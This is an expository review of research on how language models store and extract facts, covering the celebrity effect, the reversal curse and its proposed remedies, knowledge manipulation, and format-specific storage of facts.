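Web text describes famous people in many different ways, but a little-known person may appear on only one page. If extracting a fact about a person depends on having varied text about that same person, extraction should fail most often for rare facts.

A simulation by Ghosal and colleagues supports part of this prediction. They represented each fact by three tokens, one each for the subject, relation and answer, and made some subjects far more frequent than others. In fine-tuning, they replaced the relation token with a new one to imitate the change from a statement to a question. The model had stored every fact, since it could complete each one in its original form, but it answered questions about rare subjects less accurately than questions about common ones.

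Every fact had only one wording, so frequency must have caused this difference. The choice of fine-tuning facts also mattered less with more pretraining, which suggests that more exposures strengthened the rare facts. On the web, more varied wording could add to the advantage of common facts.

The celebrity effect can make rare facts easier to extract. A little-known scientist's only biography may resemble thousands of others, from which the model may already have learned to connect the facts in a biography with the person's name. If so, the facts most likely to be stored but not extractable are rare ones in an unusual format.

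### When varied contexts matter

The benefit of variety also depends on how predictable a fact's position is. *Facts in Stats* tests this with abstract data and very small transformers, with four layers and vectors of 32 entries. Each of 100 facts is a pair of tokens in a sequence of 50, and the other 48 are filler generated from one of ten templates. The researchers varied how many templates each fact appeared in during training, then tested whether a model could recall the fact in the remaining templates. The total number of appearances was about the same in every case.

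When the two tokens always had the same positions and only the filler differed between templates, low variety delayed learning only slightly, because the model could rely on those positions. When the positions varied between templates and each fact appeared in only one or two of them, the models recalled facts almost perfectly in familiar templates but often failed in new ones, and further training didn't help.

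Variety also slowed learning, so more of it is not always better when training is short. After about 3,000 updates, models trained with an intermediate number of templates per fact were the most accurate on new templates. By 16,000 updates, those trained with the most variety had caught up.

To find which parts of the network caused the failure, the researchers then trained models on low-variety data but supplied some components from a model trained on high-variety data. Supplying either the attention patterns or the token embeddings was enough for the model to learn where a fact belongs in the sequence. Recalling the right fact also required the unembedding matrix, which turns the final vector into scores, but supplying that matrix alone didn't help. Better attention was enough to remove the plateau in the biography experiments, where the models trained on varied text, but it may not be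 enough when the text has too little variety.

### Explanations instead of paraphrases

A fact such as a birthplace is easy to restate, but a scientific paper's argument or a court's reasoning can be explained in many ways. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn such material better from paraphrases of a document or from "auxiliary views", which are blog posts, textbook chapters, and questions with answers about the same document.

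The researchers collected 12 computer science papers, 12 court opinions and 12 medical case reports that were newer than the OLMo-2 models' training data. They then continued pretraining the models, adding text about the documents to each of 100 batches and filling the rest of each batch with general text. Every condition had the same number of tokens about the documents, so conditions that included auxiliary views of the documents repeated the originals less often.

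In the version closest to real pretraining, they resumed a 7-billion-parameter model's original run with a batch size of 1,024. The factual questions asked about something stated in a document, while the inference questions required combining statements. Both were multiple-choice. The researchers also measured the log probability of the correct endings of statements about the same facts:

| Text about the documents | Log probability of factual endings | Factual questions | Inference questions |
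|---|---|---|---|
| None | −16.3 | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Originals | −10.0 | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and paraphrases | −10.3 | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | −9.6 | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Auxiliary views only | −12.0 | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Paraphrases made almost no difference here, but auxiliary views improved answers to both kinds of question. The model trained only on auxiliary views answered questions best, but it gave the correct endings a lower probability than the model trained only on the originals did. Most of these endings use the documents' exact words, so again the model that was better at reproducing the text was worse at answering questions about it.

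The gains are modest compared with those in the biography experiments. Each inference score also has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points, because there were only 322 inference questions. In other runs, auxiliary views helped a 1-billion-parameter model only a little, and they generally helped more as model size increased from 7 to 32 billion parameters.

The benefit of the auxiliary views doesn't seem to come from knowledge added by the language model that wrote them. The views contained the correct answers less often than the original documents did, and views from more knowledgeable models didn't produce better results. Resemblance to test questions doesn't explain the benefit either, because textbook chapters and blog posts worked about as well as questions with answers.

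Lee and colleagues also suggest that batch size may explain conflicting results about paraphrases. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 sequences and found a large benefit from varied wording. Chang and colleagues, who normally used batches of 2,048, found that identical repetitions raised log probabilities more than paraphrases did.

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of batch size by training models on six of the documents. In small batches, repeating the original improved performance on inference tests for about 20 exposures, after which performance fell sharply. With paraphrases, performance kept improving for about 40 exposures. In larger batches, repeating the original no longer caused this decline, and at a batch size of 256 it worked nearly as well as using paraphrases. The researchers suggest that the additional general text in a large batch prevents overfitting, so paraphrases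 help less.

Batch size may be part of the explanation, but the two earlier studies differ in other ways that could matter more. Allen-Zhu and Li's batches contained only biographies, so a larger batch would not have added general text. They also trained from scratch, showed the model each person hundreds of times and tested it on questions in a new format. Chang and colleagues showed each passage to a pretrained model up to ten times and measured the probability it assigned to sentence endings. Learning a passage's wording can raise those probabilities but may not help a model answer a question that contains only the subject's name.

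## Which kinds of question a stored fact can answer

A model that has connected Anya Forger's attributes with her name can answer direct questions about her, such as where she was born, but may still fail on other questions that depend on the same facts. In *Knowledge Manipulation*, another 2023 paper in their series, Allen-Zhu and Li tested models that had been trained on five varied biographies of each person and could state nearly everyone's birth date and major. As before, they fine-tuned the models on questions about up to half of the people and tested them on the other half.

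Models sometimes failed even at plain retrieval. A model that could give a full birth date sometimes couldn't give the year alone, which always came after the month and day in the biographies, as in "October 2, 1996". When the biographies always named the employer before the city of work, models could give both in that order but often failed when they had to give the city first.

### Classification and comparison

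The next questions required one simple operation on a stored attribute. Some were about birth months. Others were about majors, to which the researchers had assigned arbitrary "luckiness" scores from 0 to 99 (Communications scored 28). The models either answered directly or first wrote down the attribute, such as "October". After fine-tuning on 50,000 people, they gave these percentages of correct answers:

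| Question | Guessing | Direct answer | Attribute written first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this person born in an even month? | 50.0 | 95.3 | 99.5 |
| Was one person born in a later month than another? | 54.2 | 85.6 | 99.0 |
| What is the remainder when the major's score is divided by 5? | 20.0 | 31.6 | 99.3 |
| Does one person's major have a higher score than another's? | 50.5 | 53.9 | 99.6 |
| What is the difference between the two scores? | 1.0 | 1.1 | 98.4 |

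Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that models can't perform even one step of manipulation on an attribute without writing it out first. The first row is an exception, but the model needed a very large number of examples to learn which of the 12 months are even. With 10,000 people in the fine-tuning data, its accuracy was 75.9%. A model fine-tuned on the same number of people to give the month as a number was right 91.6% of the time, even though the number determines whether the month is even. One possible reason is that a yes-or-no answer gives the model at most 1 bit of feedback, compared with about 3.6 bits for one of 12 numbers.

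Fine-tuning on examples with written steps didn't teach the models to answer accurately without them. When half of the fine-tuning examples included the attribute, direct answers to the comparison of majors were still only 55.0% correct. Fine-tuning a model to state people's attributes beforehand also made little difference.

The recall circuit may explain this result, though these experiments didn't test this explanation. Attention heads bring an attribute to the last position in the middle and upper layers, so few layers remain to process it. When the model writes "October", the attribute becomes an input token that every layer can process.

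GPT-4 had similar difficulties with real people. Allen-Zhu and Li chose people whose birth dates GPT-4 could state 99% of the time and asked it which of two was born earlier. It was right for 71.1% of pairs born between 1900 and 1950, but only 52.3% of pairs born between 1900 and 1910. They suggest that the difference reflects how much relevant training data GPT-4 had. The difference would also arise if GPT-4 relied on a rough idea of when each person lived, which is less useful when the birth dates are close.

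### From the attribute back to the person

The models did worst on questions that gave the attributes and asked for the person. They scored close to zero even when a question listed all six attributes and asked only for a first name. Mixing such questions into pretraining didn't help, nor did larger models or biographies of up to 5 million people. Accuracy improved only when the biographies gave some attributes before the person's name.

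Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, had described this failure a few days earlier and given it its name. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, always with the name and the description in the same order. The largest model gave these percentages of correct answers to new prompts:

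| Order in training | Prompt in the same order | Prompt in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

After training on statements that put the name before the description, the model was prompted with the description. It gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the data, so it hadn't learned even a weak association from description to name. This isn't a failure of logic, because models can reverse a statement that appears in the prompt.

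### Why a stored association has a direction

A linear associative memory shows how a fact can be in the weights but usable in only one direction. Suppose "A is B" adds v_B k_Aᵀ to the matrix W, where k_A is the key for A and v_B is the value for B. Apart from crosstalk,

W k_A ≈ v_B

Wᵀ v_B ≈ k_A

The second line shows that the matrix W contains enough information to get from B back to A. But doing so requires multiplying by the transpose of W, and the network only multiplies by W. When a question mentions B, the memory receives a key for B. Nothing from this fact is stored under that key, so the output is only crosstalk.

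Training could add a second entry, v_A k_Bᵀ, for the reverse direction, but will do so only if predicting A from B reduces the loss. In the sentence "A is B", the model predicts A before it has read B, then predicts B from A. The error on B therefore changes what the model retrieves for A, but nothing requires it to retrieve A when it reads B. Berglund and colleagues sketched this explanation and also pointed out that ROME's edits to a fact work in only one direction.

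This argument also explains why Allen-Zhu and Li's models failed the reverse questions even when the name often came after several attributes in the training text. In some of their biographies, every sentence began with the person's full name. After the first sentence, a model can predict the name by copying it from earlier in the text, without retrieving it from the attributes.

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used controlled data and attributed reversal failures to the order in which the training data names a fact's two entities, rather than to models not understanding which relations are inverses of each other. When the training data contained both orders, forward and reverse accuracy were nearly the same.

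### Attempts to remove the asymmetry

*Distilling Directional Verification* (2026) divides the proposed remedies into those that change the training data and those that change what the model has to predict. The most direct change to the data is to add the missing order. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but names and other chosen phrases intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks with the same amount of computation as standard training.

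Showing a model other facts in both orders isn't enough to make it reverse a fact it has seen in only one. Berglund and colleagues included a separate group of people described in both orders, hoping the model would learn that such statements are reversible, but it didn't help. In the celebrity effect, by contrast, varied text about some people made facts about others extractable. But those other people's biographies already required the model to predict attributes after their names, and the celebrity text only influenced which key the model used for those attributes. In the reversal tests, the text about the tested person never trains the model to make the required prediction.

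The failure can be avoided, though. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters on forward facts together with a type of example they call an identity bridge. The model succeeded on 50% of reversal tasks, compared with almost none after training on forward facts alone. They also proved that a one-layer transformer can learn to reverse facts this way. Allen-Zhu and Li's claim that left-to-right models can't reverse facts at all is therefore too strong.

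Changing the training objective can also help, but it doesn't necessarily produce a single stored fact that the model can use in both directions. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested two objectives that hide parts of a sentence. One was BERT's standard objective of filling in hidden words. The other trained an ordinary left-to-right model to read a fact with part of it hidden and then predict the complete fact. If the hidden part was the name, the model had already read the description when it predicted the name.

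On invented celebrities whose facts appeared in only one order, BERT correctly answered 86.4% of reverse questions and a Gemma model trained with the second objective answered 45.0%. Ordinary training gave accuracy close to zero. BERT and Gemma differ in much more than their objectives, so the gap between their scores is hard to interpret. When the researchers never hid the name during training, accuracy fell to zero in both models. Seeing text on both sides was therefore not enough, and the models also had to be trained to predict the name from the description.

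Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the MLP activations for a fact and its reverse, and found them far apart. If the model had learned a general operation for reversing facts, the difference between the two vectors should also have had a recognisable direction, but linear classifiers often couldn't distinguish it from the difference between two separate facts. They conclude that the models stored a fact and its reverse as separate entries. The distances are averages over only 20 facts, and a linear classifier would miss a nonlinear connection, but the result agrees with the matrix example, in which a fact and its reverse need separate keys.

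*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites recent studies in which reversal failures persisted in masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens in any order. These models should have fewer such failures because their training includes predictions in both directions. The paper's explanation is that an update that teaches a model a fact in one direction may not affect the other, even if the model is capable of the reverse prediction.

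### Reversal in recent models

The training data of large models often contains the same fact in both orders, which can hide the problem, so it should be most visible when one order is rare. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities and got a correct answer 79% of the time. They then gave it the parents it had named correctly and asked for their famous child. GPT-4 named the child for only 33% of these parents, even though one correct answer in ten attempts was enough. The web contains many pages about Tom Cruise that mention his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but few that begin with her.

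In Calderon and colleagues' 2026 test on facts from Wikipedia, the gap was smaller but present in 12 of 13 models. Without intermediate reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it encoded when asked direct questions and 74% when asked reverse ones. The difference from the GPT-4 result doesn't measure progress, because the two tests used different facts. The selection of facts also favours direct questions, since a fact counts as encoded if the model can supply it in its original order.

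Reasoning before answering reduced GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice questions, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. Both results could also occur if the models stored only the forward association. For example, one of the tested facts is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A multiple-choice question that asks which band played there includes "Oasis" among the options, so a model can recall what it knows about each band and check whether the club comes up. A model that reasons first can do the same with candidates it generates itself.

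Some apparent failures also come from unfair tests. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) stresses that swapping the two parts of a statement doesn't always give a valid reverse. For example, "Ottawa is a city in Canada" doesn't imply that the answer to "Name a city in Canada" should be Ottawa.

### One fact in six formats

Reversal changes which part of a fact the model has to supply. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) instead changed the type of task. They tested each of 230 facts from five relations, such as countries and their capitals, in six formats: completing a sentence, filling in a blank, answering an open question, choosing the right option, choosing the wrong option, and judging whether a statement is true.

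They tracked these facts over 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, 100 of them from pretraining. A fact "emerges" in a format when the average probability of the right answer, adjusted for guessing, first exceeds 0.6. A format emerges when the model can retrieve at least a quarter of the facts in it. If all formats read from the same store, then

E(fact, format) ≤ max(E(fact, any other format), E(format))

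where E is the checkpoint of emergence. Suppose the model can complete "The capital of France is" at checkpoint 20 and becomes competent at judging statements at checkpoint 35. It should then recognise "Paris is the capital of France" as true by checkpoint 35. If it does so only at checkpoint 60, the case counts against a shared store.

Of the 1,031 combinations that could test the prediction, 47.9% violated it. In the 32-billion-parameter model, 50.3% did. Facts the model could already produce in its own words often emerged in other formats on time, but facts it could only recognise among options usually didn't.

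These delays are weaker evidence of separate storage than they may seem. A model that can retrieve a quarter of the facts in a format is probably still learning that format, and a fact may lag only because its probability is just below 0.6. Some facts may also suit a format better than others. For example, a multiple-choice question about Australia's capital is harder if Sydney is one of the options, regardless of where the model stores "Canberra".

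The second part of the study looked for the parameters involved, using four other models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. For each combination of fact and format, Elhelo and colleagues trained a mask that selects a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons. The set had to meet three conditions:

- Removing it makes the model fail on that fact in that format.
- Restoring its activations brings back the answer when the prompt no longer names the subject.
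- Neither intervention has much effect on the same fact in other formats or on other facts in the same format.

They found such sets for all the relations and models they tested. For countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing a set reduced accuracy on its own fact and format by 29–89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. They measured these drops using wordings they hadn't used to find the sets.

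This is difficult to reconcile with a fact that is stored once and read by many general routes, because damage to the store should then affect the fact in every format, and damage to a route should affect every fact that uses it. But the method doesn't reveal how much the formats share. It penalises any parameter set that affects other formats, so it tends to exclude shared components, even if they contribute most to recalling the fact. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that other parameters may contribute to a fact without appearing in the sets. The result therefore rules out an entirely shared store but is compatible with a shared core and some additional parameters for each format.

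Written reasoning seems to use several of these sets. In tests on landmarks and their countries in Gemma-2-9B, removing the set for the tested format cut accuracy by 20–72% for direct answers, but by only 12–30% with reasoning. Removing the most damaging set from another format cut accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers and by 11–31% with reasoning. A model that writes several sentences about a landmark can retrieve its country in more than one way, but it also has more chances to make a mistake.

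### Co-occurrence and association

If how a model can use a fact depends on how it stored it, the training text should influence which questions the model can answer. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, compared two ways of teaching invented facts about countries, cities and animals. The first stated each fact plainly in ten wordings, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton". The second implied each fact without stating it. For example, a passage might give London, Paris and Rome the colours red, green and blue, then say that the capital of France is green. To predict "green", the model has to work out that the capital is Paris.

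After fine-tuning, an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 model gave these percentages of correct answers:

| Type of question | Plain statements | Indirect references |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 100 | 100 |
| Multiple choice | 58.2 | 98.8 |
| Reverse question | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| Comparison using common sense | 65.0 | 84.0 |
| Two facts combined | 38.8 | 92.5 |

The model trained on plain statements gave the right city nearly the same probability after "is not" as after "is". Zhang, Li and Wu take this as evidence that the model had learned only which words occur together. Negation lowered the probability of the right city in the model trained on indirect references.

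The high scores on reverse questions are consistent with the earlier failures. In the example passage, the city comes before the country, so the indirect references may have partly supplied the order that reverse questions need. The 52.5% score after plain statements is more surprising, but it may reflect the small dataset of 20 pairs of facts or the five worked examples in each test prompt. Indirect references also resemble some of the tests more closely than plain statements do, because both require the model to pick one of several named candidates.

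The researchers also reset the fine-tuned weights to their original values, one layer after another, to see which layers mattered. Direct answers depended mainly on the middle layers after fine-tuning on plain statements, but on the lowest third after fine-tuning on indirect references. This makes sense if a model learning from an indirect reference needs "Paris" early enough to look up its colour in later layers, while a model learning from a plain statement only needs to output the right word at the end.

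### Linear readability before fine-tuning

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, studied which facts a model can use when it learns something new. They took a relation that pretrained models had already learned, such as places and their continents, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary animal, so that Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned a model on some of the places, without mentioning continents, and tested it on the rest. A model that has learned that the emblem of Paris is a crab can give the right answer for Munich only if it uses what the two cities have in common.

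A linear probe was also trained, before fine-tuning, to read the original answer from the vector at the subject's last token. Across 70 relations, the probe's accuracy correlated strongly with how well the new relation generalized, at 0.87 to 0.92 in each of 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The model's own accuracy on the original relation was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. After adjusting for that accuracy, the number of answers and subjects, and how often the subjects occur in a large text corpus, the probe's correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82.

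We should expect some correlation because the probe and the fine-tuned model have nearly the same task, which is to learn from the same subjects how to sort other subjects into the same groups. Mehri and Schütze didn't change how linearly a model represented a relation, so they can't establish that linearity causes generalization. But the fine-tuned models' mistakes support a connection. When a fine-tuned model chose the wrong animal, the researchers converted that animal back to the original answer and checked which of several possible explanations had pointed to that answer. If more than one had, they split the credit for the error equally. The probe's top three answers received 21.5% of the credit for all errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers. The pretrained model's own top three received 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

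In the relations this study tested, several subjects share each answer, as several countries share a continent. The result provides little evidence about facts such as capitals, where each subject has its own answer and there is no group to generalize from.

### Whether one account covers these results

A simple account would be that a model can use a fact to answer many kinds of question if the fact is part of the subject's representation, in a form that doesn't depend on the type of question. This fits the experiments in which models could answer direct questions only after connecting attributes with names, and the success of linear probes on the subject's vector. Reversal limits this account but doesn't contradict it, since a model can't use the subject's representation to answer a question that doesn't name the subject.

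Models have more trouble with classification and comparison. Allen-Zhu and Li's models linked majors to names so well that a linear classifier could read the major from the name alone, but the models could hardly compare two majors without writing them down first. Mehri and Schütze's models did better at learning a new label for an old answer, needing as few as 25 subjects in some relations. Replacing an answer with another word is simpler than combining two answers, so a model may be able to use a fact for the first task but not the second.

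The layer at which an attribute becomes available may explain part of the difference. Allen-Zhu and Li probed the final layer, where an attribute can be read but it is too late for the model to use it in further computation. The indirect references that Zhang, Li and Wu used seem to have placed facts in lower layers, and their model could then combine two facts without writing out the first. Nobody has shown that moving the same fact to a lower layer makes it usable in this way.

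The claim that facts are stored independently of format is the least secure part of the account. In Elhelo and colleagues' masking experiments, retrieval in each format depended on some parameters specific to that format, even though the models could retrieve the facts in every format tested, as if each fact had a single general representation. A well-known fact may therefore be widely usable partly because the model has learned it several times, from statements, questions and quizzes that each trained it to make a different prediction.
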